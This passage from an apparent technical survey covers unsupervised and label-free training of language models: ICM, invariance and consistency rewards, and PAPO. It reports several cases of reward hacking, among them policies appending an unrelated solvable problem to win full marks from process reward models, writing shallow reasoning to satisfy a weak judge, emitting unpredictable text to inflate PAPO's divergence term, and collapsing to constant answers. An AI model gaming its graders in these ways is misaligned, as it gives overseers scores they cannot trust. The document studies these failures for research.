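The correct labels score highest, but only narrowly. With α above about 2.1, the all-true labels would score highest despite the contradiction. If the model predicted city-size labels more confidently than capital-status labels, giving each a probability of 0.85, the third row would score highest, at −0.65. The consistency rule can't prevent this because the labels in that row don't contradict each other.

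### The search

A set of 256 claims has 2²⁵⁶ possible labellings, so ICM can't score them all. It uses a form of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims.
2. Pick a claim, labelled or not, and let the model propose its label, with the other labelled claims in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try the permitted combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
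4. Accept the new set if its score is higher. If the score is lower by an amount $\Delta$, accept it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower the temperature $T$ and repeat from step 2.

The temperature starts at 10, where the search has a 95% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 0.5. At the minimum temperature of 0.01, the chance is practically zero.

Suppose the search has labelled claims 1 and 3 true and claim 4 false, and the model now proposes "true" for claim 2. That contradicts claim 1, so the repair step compares labelling claims 1 and 2 as T, F with labelling them F, T. The first option gives T, F, T, F for claims 1 to 4, which matches the capital-city pattern, while the second gives F, T, T, F, which matches no pattern in the table. The repair step therefore keeps claim 1 as true and changes claim 2 to false.

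Because the search can revisit old labels, wrong initial labels do limited damage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, starting ICM with every label wrong lowered accuracy only moderately. Dropping the consistency rules also did moderate harm there. But on Alpaca, where the claims say which of two responses is better, the search without those rules almost always ended with every claim given the same label.

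### Why coherent labels might be correct

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint log-probability of all the labels, calculated in sequence with each label conditioned on the ones before it. ICM maximises a variant in which each label is conditioned on all the others.

ICM's mutual predictability measures how well the labels predict one another, so it can miss how plausible they are as a group. Suppose a model is certain that two claims have the same label, and gives 90% probability to both being true and 10% to both being false. Mutual predictability is 0 for either pair of labels, because each label is certain given the other, whereas the sequential score is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for labeling both true and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for labeling both false.

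Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that favour labels with a short description, using the best available approximation to the process that produces the correct labels gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available in practice. The proof concerns the sequential score and assumes that some correct labels are available, so it applies to ICM only by analogy. Still, it shows that success requires the patterns the model expects to resemble those in the correct labels.

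### Relabelling in folds

The basic search takes a lot of compute because, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), every check of the score needs one pass through the model for each claim labelled so far. Labelling 256 claims therefore takes at least 33,000 passes, which took hours with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end GPUs. All the labelled claims also have to fit in one prompt.

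Another version of ICM therefore replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels every claim on its own, and a repair step removes contradictions. The software then splits the data into folds, keeping claims that could contradict each other in the same fold. With 5,000 claims in five folds, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on 4,000 labels and uses that copy to relabel the other 1,000, then does the same for each remaining fold. This version also simplifies repairs by keeping the most confident label in each group of related claims and changing the others to fit it. The process repeats for several rounds.

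Each new label comes from a copy that wasn't trained on the old label for that claim, so the copy can't repeat a label it memorised. This doesn't protect against a mistake that appears in every fold. For example, if the first labels favour large cities in every fold, every copy learns to favour large cities.

### How accurate the labels are

ICM's developers fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and measured accuracy on held-out claims. In their GSM8K task, the model judges whether a proposed solution is correct. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an older unsupervised method, trains a *probe* (a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations) to give confident, opposite scores to a claim and its negation.

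| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or training | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Training on benchmark or human labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

ICM came within about a point of the benchmark labels on the first two tasks and beat human labels on the third. It also beat randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, so robustness to noise can't explain the result.

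But Shrivastava and colleagues found reasons for caution. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which probably lowered the scores in the first row and made the improvement look larger. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rules grouped answers that had the same correct label. When asked for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, a model might see several wrong answers along with a rule that they are all true or all false. If one is obviously wrong, the model can infer that the rest are too, using a rule that came from the answer key.

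They also had trouble reproducing the search. On Alpaca, with settings the developers had confirmed, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well on the same tasks. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that showing the model examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Another method, *bootstrapping*, uses the model's predictions from one round as the example labels in the next. Fine-tuning on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, did almost as well as using correct labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, though not on TruthfulQA. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the search itself helps.

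Scale is another problem. With the full training sets, which were more than ten times larger, correct labels improved fine-tuned accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Keeping one fixed set of labels prevented this drop, much as stored votes stabilised majority-vote training. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale.

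### From labels to a reward model and an assistant

An experiment in training an assistant with ICM started with nearly 400,000 pairs of responses from the data used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. ICM directly labelled only 6,000 of the pairs, about 1.5%, using Claude 3 Haiku to judge which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on those labels then labelled the remaining pairs, and a second was trained on the full set.

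The final reward model picked the better response 75.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. The developers then used each reward model to train the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000 episodes. A third reward model, from the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the two assistants and preferred the one trained without human labels 60% of the time. The public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer, won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-supervised assistant.

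Human labels did better against ICM's labels when the model was stronger. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the ICM reward model scored 79% on RewardBench, but the one trained on human labels scored higher on average. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of the test, where most reward models scored close to chance and the human-supervised one scored 66%. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with ICM's reward model matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better at chat and safety but worse at maths and coding.

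Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, repeated the pipeline with moral judgements. Their data came from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced opinions on everyday behaviour, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They used ICM to label 4,000 seed examples and a first reward model, based on Mistral, to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. They then trained a final reward model on all of them. Its judgements matched the crowd's in 71.3% to 75.4% of cases, close to the rate for the human-supervised version. After 10,000 episodes, the policy trained with this reward model won 71.7% of comparisons with the policy trained on human labels.

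ICM's labels on a sample of Norm Bank were at least 81% accurate, so some accuracy may have been lost between the search and the final reward model, although the two figures come from different samples. The win rate is harder to interpret because Alizadeh and colleagues don't identify the judge when they describe the comparison. If the judge was the unsupervised reward model, the policy trained with it had an obvious advantage.

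"Accuracy" also has a narrower meaning here than in maths. It measures agreement with the survey participants, so a widely shared prejudice can count as a correct answer.

### When another feature is easier to predict

In the capitals example, the labels that followed city size failed only because they were slightly harder for the model to predict. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which other features compete more strongly with truth. They tested prompting methods and linear probes, including CCS, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

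**Salient features other than truth.** Canavan and colleagues showed a model pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. In one experiment, they added a remark attributing one solution in each pair, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

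A second experiment used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. A third experiment used news-site comments, and the methods mostly detected toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

Data for detecting malicious code is usually imbalanced, with many safe examples and few malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, with training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5.

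When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The direction of the imbalance also mattered on GSM8K, where CCS did much worse when every training solution was right than when the set was balanced, but at least as well when every solution was wrong.

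The last dataset introduces impossible tasks by mixing maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of score variance in an equal mixture that came from the maths. This share is 50% if both kinds of claim have the same spread of scores, and 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but no unsupervised method reached 60% on this measure. Their companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

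Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining many probes would help, since at least some of them might track truth. In one version, each probe in turn labels the training data and gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, or −1 if it doesn't. Ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations were the only methods to favour factual accuracy over political leaning when asked to. They failed on the news comments, where only bootstrapping worked. Without correct labels, a user wouldn't know which method to choose for a new task.

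### What the stress tests imply for ICM

None of these experiments used ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapping gives labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. The bootstrapping results are therefore the most relevant. Bootstrapping followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy, avoided the mistake with news comments, and was overconfident about political opinions.

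Unlike bootstrapping, ICM scores the whole set of labels and applies consistency rules, but neither is an obvious defence. The professor agrees with exactly one solution in each pair, so labels that follow the professor break no rule, and they would score higher if they were easier for the model to predict. ICM probably shares bootstrapping's weakness, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Class imbalance could make the problem worse. If 99% of the command sequences are safe, labeling all of them safe is 99% accurate and highly predictable, but it finds no malicious code. ICM's benchmarks contain related claims that force some labels to differ, but a collection of unrelated command sequences might not have such constraints.

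### Exploitation during later training

The stress tests measure label error before any policy trains on the result. Exploitation happens later, when a policy finds outputs the reward model overrates. This can happen even if every label was correct, because the policy may write text unlike anything in the labelled data.

The assistants trained with ICM's reward models did well in their final comparisons. This is evidence that they didn't severely exploit those reward models within 20,000 episodes, at least where the judge was independent. But a win rate measured only at the end of training doesn't show whether quality had peaked earlier or how more training would affect it.

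The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from reward models that were trained by other methods, also without correct answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) covers process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained against two of them with a reward only for the whole response, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. A third reward model, which judged only outcomes, was not exploited until about step 400. Accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero in these runs. The policies had learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one that they could solve, and the reward models gave full marks for the second solution.

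That solution was correct, but the reward model graded the wrong problem, so more accurate labels on ordinary answers would not have fixed the flaw. The policy trained on self-certainty with a frozen scorer had learned the same trick, although its reward came from token probabilities.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is also a poor predictor of how it will behave under optimisation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reaches that conclusion for models that grade reasoning steps. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that its reward models' benchmark rankings didn't predict their rankings in best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several outputs. ICM's lead of 75.0% to 72.2% on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence about which reward model would withstand longer training.

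The kind of label error may matter more. As with the flipped rewards in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, errors that follow a rule are likely to do more harm than random ones. For example, if a reward model has learned to favor answers that cite professors, a policy can get a higher reward by citing one in every answer. ICM looks for labels that follow a predictable pattern, so its errors are likely to follow one too. Researchers could test this directly by training policies against two equally accurate reward models, one with ICM's errors and one with random errors, and comparing the quality of the policies' answers throughout training.

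## Rewarding answers that survive a reworded question

A majority vote compares many answers to one prompt, so a misleading phrase in that prompt can spoil most of the votes at once. With an *invariance reward*, the designer changes the question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and the policy earns more when its answers to the different versions agree. A mistake that depends on one phrase then no longer earns the full reward, although a mistake that the policy makes under every phrasing still does.

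### Three wordings of one question

Take three versions of a simple problem:

1. Ann has 12 apples, 4 fewer than Ben. How many does Ben have?
2. Ben has 4 more apples than Ann, who has 12. How many does Ben have?
3. If Ben gave away 4 apples, he would have 12, the same as Ann. How many does Ben have?

The correct answer is 16, but the word "fewer" in the first version can lead the policy to subtract and answer 8. Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for each version, and each rollout's reward is the fraction of rollouts on the other two versions that give the same answer. The counts in the table are invented.

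| Version | Rollouts answering 16 | Rollouts answering 8 | Reward for 16 | Reward for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A majority vote on version 1 alone would give the answer 8 a reward of 1 and 16 a reward of 0. The invariance reward is higher for 16 than for 8 on all three versions. But if five of the eight rollouts subtracted on every version, the invariance reward would be 0.63 for 8 and 0.38 for 16, the same as the share of matching answers on a single prompt.

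### Are right answers more stable than wrong ones?

Invariance rewards depend on models keeping right answers more often than wrong ones when a question is reworded. *Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by assuming that the right answer has roughly the same probability under any two wordings with the same meaning, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. As evidence, it reports that the language models tested kept right answers after a rewording significantly more often than wrong ones.

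Under that assumption, simply pooling the votes from two wordings can still fail. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.35 under both. One wrong answer has 0.60 under the first wording and 0.15 under the second, so it wins the pooled vote by 0.75 to 0.70. Self-Harmony instead picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two probabilities,

$$\frac{2\,p_0\,p_1}{p_0+p_1}$$

which is 0.35 for the right answer and 0.24 for the wrong one, because the harmonic mean penalises a low value under either wording. The policy writes the rewordings itself during training. With 16 rollouts on the original question and 16 on rewordings, Llama-3.1-8B went from 60.5% to 91.6% on GSM8K, and Wang and colleagues report no failed training runs.

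*TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption fragile for questions about images, because blurring a diagram or rephrasing a reference to it can make the evidence harder to use. The right answer might then have probability 0.6 on the original question and 0.1 on the altered version, while a wrong answer has 0.3 on both. The pooled vote would choose the right answer, by 0.7 to 0.6, but the harmonic mean would choose the wrong one, by 0.30 to 0.17.

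Lyu and colleagues prove that the harmonic score equals an answer's average support divided by 1 plus a measure of how much that support varies between versions. So the harmonic mean can overturn a wrong pooled vote only if the wrong answer's support varies more than the right answer's by a large enough margin. Their method gives less weight to kinds of alteration that shift the model's confidence a lot. They acknowledge that such a shift could mean the alteration either damaged the evidence or exposed a mistake.

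### Co-rewarding with rephrased questions

Zhang and colleagues built two main versions of Co-rewarding. The first, Co-rewarding-I, gets its pseudo-labels from rephrased questions:

1. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question with new wording and a new real-world setting, under instructions to keep the mathematics and the answer the same.
2. The policy answers the original question eight times and the rewritten one eight times.
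3. The software takes a majority vote within each group.
4. Each rollout earns 1 if it matches the majority answer of the *other* group, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO computes advantages within each group, and the training objective adds the two groups together.

When the groups disagree, swapping the labels pushes each group towards the other's answer, so the two updates partly work against each other. In the apple problem, the three rollouts that answered 16 on version 1 get an advantage of +1.29, as they should. But on version 2, the pseudo-label is 8, so the one rollout that gave that answer gets +2.65 and the seven correct ones get −0.38. If all eight rollouts on version 2 had answered 16, they would all have received a reward of 0 and provided no signal, leaving only the helpful correction on version 1.

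### Co-rewarding with a reference model

Co-rewarding-II doesn't reword anything. It gets its pseudo-labels from a second copy of the model, called the teacher, which changes more slowly than the policy:

1. The teacher starts as an exact copy of the policy.
2. At each training step, the software moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the policy's. The new teacher is α times the old teacher plus (1 − α) times the policy, with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run.
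3. The teacher answers the question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The policy answers the same question eight times and earns 1 for each match.

This checks for agreement over time instead of across wordings. On that schedule, the original model still makes up about 22% of the teacher after 300 steps. As with stored labels, a policy gains little by answering 0 to everything, unless the teacher also drifts toward that answer.

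The teacher is a compromise between two setups from earlier experiments, one using votes by the current policy and the other using stored votes by the original model. Updating the teacher seems worthwhile. After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 92.4% on GSM8K with an updated teacher, but 89.5% when Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher. The updated teacher's pseudo-labels also became more accurate, while the frozen teacher's accuracy stayed about the same.

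### Comparison with simpler rewards

The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy in percent after training on MATH and on DAPO-14k, an English version of DAPO with about 14,100 problems.

| Reward | MATH: MATH500 | MATH: GSM8K | MATH: AMC | DAPO: MATH500 | DAPO: GSM8K | DAPO: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 78.6 | 89.8 | 51.2 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |
| Self-certainty | 71.6 | 71.8 | 38.9 | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 |
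| Negative entropy | 77.0 | 88.1 | 47.4 | 76.6 | 82.8 | 43.4 |
| Majority voting | 77.4 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 78.8 | 91.3 | 46.1 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 78.0 | 88.9 | 45.9 | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 |

After training on MATH, both versions score close to majority voting, and negative entropy beats them on AMC. The differences are larger after training on DAPO, where the teacher version beats every other label-free reward in the table. It also beats the answer key on GSM8K, the easiest of the three tests, but trails it on the other two.

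The DAPO scores for the three simpler rewards come from before their runs collapsed. Afterwards all three scored 2.8% on MATH500, so the table understates the advantage of a stable run. The self-certainty model also became much worse at predicting a program's output, with accuracy falling from 50.1% to 8.1%, while the majority-voting model barely changed, going from 53.0% to 52.8%. The majority-voting result fits the earlier picture of a policy that keeps its ability to reason but gives a constant final answer.

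Simpler rewards also did as well or better in several other settings:

- Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH scored between 15.6% and 15.8% on AIME 2024 with each of the three simpler rewards, 15.1% with rephrased questions and 14.5% with the teacher. These gaps are too small to mean much on 30 problems.
- The same model trained on DAPO reached 82.0% on MATH500 with self-certainty, 78.4% with rephrased questions and 80.6% with the teacher.
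- Trained on OpenRS, a set of 7,000 problems, it reached 82.6% on MATH500 with self-certainty. That beat both versions of Co-rewarding and the answer key, which gave 80.2%.

Much of the benefit of rephrasing may come from having more questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary majority voting on the original and rephrased questions together, without swapping labels. Qwen3-8B-Base then reached 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 89.8% using the original questions alone and 93.7% using Co-rewarding-I. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the unswapped version did better than Co-rewarding-I on GSM8K and worse on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues credit the swap with preventing collapse, but it accounts for only a small part of the accuracy gain in these results.

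Co-rewarding-I needs no answer key, but it does rely on a capable second model to rewrite the questions. When the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did the rewriting, it succeeded on only 2,060 of the 7,500 MATH questions, and the trained model's GSM8K score fell to 87.4%.

Co-rewarding-I stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DAPO rewrites were too similar to the originals, and when they used a model to score the differences, they did find smaller changes in vocabulary and sentence structure. Another plausible explanation is that DAPO's problems are harder and its runs were longer, at 300 to 330 steps instead of 170 to 220. Both favour a policy that gives the same answer to every question, and rewording the questions does nothing to discourage that.

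### Tests in which the answer must change

A policy that answers 0 to all three apple problems is perfectly consistent. More wordings wouldn't help, because it would answer 0 to those too. The designer has to change the problem in a way that should change the answer. For example, Ben's total should rise by 8 if Ann has 20 apples instead of 12, and by 1 if the difference is 5 instead of 4.

| What the policy does | All three wordings | Ann has 20 | Difference is 5 |
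|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the largest number | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Subtracts | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Adds | 16 | 24 | 17 |

All four policies pass the invariance test. Requiring a different answer after each edit rules out the first two, but the policy that subtracts still passes. Requiring the answer to rise by exactly 8 and exactly 1 rules out that policy too, though one that always adds one apple too many would still pass. Specifying the change more precisely rules out more wrong policies, but it requires the designer to know more about the solution.

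A reward for changed answers alone would be just as easy to exploit, since a policy could give a new answer every time. The reward should therefore combine both kinds of test. Both apply what software testers call *metamorphic relations*, which are rules for how a program's output should respond to a known change in its input. These rules are useful when nobody knows the correct output.

### Stay and change relations in one reward

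Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, trained models on both kinds of relation, using small artificial rule systems. In one example, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, another permits entry during an emergency rescue, and the second takes priority. A program called a solver works out that Alice may enter. Four kinds of edit then produce new versions of the case:

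| Edit | New verdict | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the facts and rules | Permitted | Must stay |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Permitted | Must stay |
| Remove the emergency | Forbidden | Must change |
| Remove the priority between the rules | Unresolved conflict | Must change |

The model receives both versions of a case and has to describe the difference by naming the kind of edit and listing any changes to the verdict, the supporting facts and rules, the status of each argument and the conflicts between arguments. The solver supplies the correct description, so this reward isn't label-free. It tests whether reliable stay and change relations make a good training signal.

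Verdicts alone are a poor target here because few verdicts are possible. When Zhang fine-tuned a model only on correct verdicts, its verdict accuracy reached 100%, but it never produced a fully correct explanation of why a wrong verdict was wrong.

Zhang compared three rewards in GRPO. The *answer-only* reward checks whether the model describes the change in verdict correctly, with small terms for format and length. The *exact-match* reward mainly pays for a description that is right in every field. The third, *MR-GRPO*, gives partial credit:

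$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + R_{\text{schema}} + g\,R_{\text{sem}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

The first term, $R_{\text{rel}}$, rewards naming the right kind of edit. It also gives some credit for putting the edit in the right family, must-stay or must-change, and subtracts a penalty for the wrong family. $R_{\text{sem}}$ rewards the listed changes, scaled by a factor $g$, and the other two terms cover format and length. The reward favours an unchanged verdict and empty lists for a must-stay edit, and a changed verdict and non-empty lists for a must-change edit.

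Suppose a model correctly reports that Alice's verdict changes from permitted to an unresolved conflict, but wrongly attributes the change to the missing emergency. The answer-only reward counts this response as correct. Under exact matching, the response does not earn the main reward. MR-GRPO gives credit for the verdict and the family, but not for the kind of edit.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 240 test pairs, averaged over three runs of 40 steps.

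| Share correct | Exact match | Answer-only | MR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit | 0.608 | 0.540 | 0.594 |
| Stay or change family | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.781 |
| Change in verdict | 0.610 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| Change in support | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.621 |
| All four change fields | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.443 |

The answer-only reward made the model more likely to claim that an edit changed something, a shortcut that helped on must-change pairs but caused mistakes on must-stay ones. This is the opposite of the constant-answer exploit. MR-GRPO matched the answer-only reward on verdicts while staying close to exact matching on the two families. It also reduced the share of logged groups in which all rollouts earned the same reward, and so gave no training signal, from 44% under exact matching to 11%.

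The gains are modest, though. MR-GRPO got all four change fields right only 1.2 percentage points more often than exact matching did. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correctly named edits rose from 24.2% under exact matching to 33.8% under MR-GRPO, but the model chose the right family only 37.5% of the time. Giving every pair the same label would score 50% on family, because the test contains equal numbers of each edit. On new types of rule system, Qwen3-1.7B named the edit correctly in 25.8% of cases with either reward, about the same as guessing among four labels.

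These experiments also don't show whether combining the relations would prevent collapse in label-free training. The runs lasted only 40 to 60 steps, and the solver's correct descriptions already kept a constant response from gaining reward on half of the pairs. A direct test would add must-change questions to Co-rewarding-I on DAPO and continue training past the point where Co-rewarding-I collapsed.

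### When a small model judges consistency

Outside artificial worlds, there is usually no solver to check whether two statements agree, so a language model has to do it. *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this check fails, using multiple-choice exams in law and medicine. It checked whether the reasoning in a response agrees with the response's final answer, instead of comparing answers across wordings.

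Ordinary training with an answer key raised accuracy on the law questions, but it also raised the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option from 7% to 31%. To fix this, they added a second model as a judge, which reads the reasoning and lists the options that the reasoning supports. The policy loses a point if the list doesn't match its final answer, or if the judge can't find a clear verdict on the options.

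The judge doesn't need to know any law or medicine, which is why Lin and colleagues hoped a small model would do. They measured how many inconsistencies different Qwen2.5 models caught, using the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the reference. The 7B model caught 94%, the 1.5B model 40% and the 0.5B model 21%. (DeepSeek-V3 is itself an imperfect reference, since its judgements had a correlation of only 0.61 with a human annotator's.)

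With the 1.5B judge, the policy learned to write simple, superficial reasoning that the judge could easily parse. A short, plain argument for option B is consistent with the answer B even if it is weak. A careful analysis of a hard case gives a weak judge more chances to misread it and penalize the response. The 7B judge had a similar effect when Lin and colleagues used it from the start of training, and responses became much shorter.

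Lin and colleagues responded by splitting training into two stages. The first uses 500 questions and rewards the policy for discussing the options one at a time, whether or not it answers correctly. This teaches the policy to write reasoning that the judge can follow without simplifying it. The second stage drops that requirement and adds the consistency penalty and a reward for choosing exactly the right set of options. They also recombined options from easy questions into new questions to make guessing harder.

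With the 7B judge, the full method raised consistency from 75.3% to 91.8%, averaged over the two subjects. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 51.4% to 58.9%, but final-answer accuracy barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.3%. Legal and medical experts rated the correctness of the reasoning slightly higher, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.3.

The full method still led to superficial reasoning with the 1.5B judge, so the two stages don't make up for a judge that is too weak. Replacing the judge with fixed text patterns lowered accuracy by 11.4%, and the policy wrote shorter responses, mainly to match the patterns.

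## Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence

A model asked how many wheels a car in a photo has will probably answer four, however the question is worded. It might also answer four with the photo covered up, because most cars have four wheels. Unlike an invariance reward, a *sensitivity reward* can detect that the answer doesn't depend on the photo. The training software scores an output with the evidence present and again with the evidence masked or altered, then rewards the model for the difference between the scores. For questions about pictures, designers usually add this reward to one for correct answers.

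### Masking most of the picture

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced PAPO in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that takes pictures and text, using GRPO and an answer key. They then examined 200 of its mistakes by hand and traced 67% to misperceiving the picture, such as matching a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

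PAPO keeps the answer key and adds a term that rewards use of the picture. After the policy writes a rollout, the software blacks out a random 60% or so of the picture's small square patches and recalculates the probabilities of the same tokens. Training then maximises

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big) - \eta_1 H[\pi] - \eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]$$

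where $q$ is the question, $I$ the full picture and $I_{\text{mask}}$ the masked one. The last two terms penalise entropy, and Wang and colleagues added them to stop an exploit described below. The coefficient γ is usually 0.01 or 0.02.

Suppose a diagram labels one side of a triangle 7. With the full diagram, the model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1. With the masked diagram, these become 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.79 nats.

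PAPO raised the 3B model's average accuracy from 47.9% with plain GRPO to 49.9%, and the 7B model's from 58.8% to 61.7%. On the four tests that depend most on the picture, the 7B model's average rose from 54.1% to 59.4%. About three quarters of that improvement came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

The largest reported gain, 17.5% in relative terms, needs a similar qualification because it compares PAPO with a run that collapsed late in training. That run used DAPO, a variant of GRPO from the same project as the DAPO maths problems. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy penalty to it, its average rose from 55.0% to 62.3%, within a point of PAPO's 63.2%.

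PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. But in a sample of 60 questions that the GRPO model got wrong because of perception errors, PAPO answered only 41% correctly. It still made perception errors on another 24% and made other kinds of mistakes on 25%.

### Increasing the divergence without seeing better

The full and masked pictures go through the same network, so a policy can increase the divergence by getting worse at masked pictures. In the triangle example, suppose the probability of "7" stays at 0.9 with the full diagram but falls from 0.3 to 0.01 with the masked one. The divergence, which has no upper limit, rises from 0.79 to 3.82 nats, although the model reads the full diagram no better than before.

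Another weakness of PAPO is that text can raise the objective by becoming more likely when the picture is masked. This happens because PAPO estimates the divergence as $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the probability of the rollout with the full picture divided by its probability with the masked one. The estimate is zero when $r = 1$ and positive otherwise. For example, it is 0.31 when $r = 2$ and 0.19 when $r = 0.5$.

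PAPO also follows the gradient of this term directly, the same design that collapsed when Zhao and colleagues maximised self-certainty.

Without the entropy terms and with γ at 0.02, the 7B model also collapsed. Its responses often started on the problem and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated them about 18% less related to the question than the GRPO model's responses. The divergence also varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the term by writing unpredictable text.

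Several training measurements showed the problem. The accuracy reward collapsed, more tokens reached GRPO's clipping limit, and entropy rose with both the full and the masked picture. The paper also reports a sharp fall in the "Implicit Perception Loss", its name for the divergence term. Because training minimises a loss but maximises this divergence, the fall most likely means the divergence rose.

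Collapse was more likely with larger models, higher values of γ and completely black pictures. The 3B model improved with γ at 0.02, but at 0.04 its average accuracy fell to 34.4% and the entropy terms could not prevent collapse.

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to stabilise the 7B run at γ = 0.02. Penalising entropy only on the masked picture delayed the collapse, and the other three methods prevented it.

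| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without PAPO | 58.8% |
| PAPO with a stronger KL penalty | 60.4% |
| PAPO with an entropy penalty on the full picture | 61.1% |
| PAPO with entropy penalties on both pictures | 61.7% |

(The paper writes entropy as the log-probability without a minus sign. Taken literally, the penalty would increase entropy, so this is probably a slip.)

The penalties must be strong enough to prevent collapse. With both coefficients at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the run still collapsed in its later stages. Its final average was still 59.4%, above plain GRPO, and it scored 92.5% on counting, so a good benchmark average doesn't rule out this kind of hacking.

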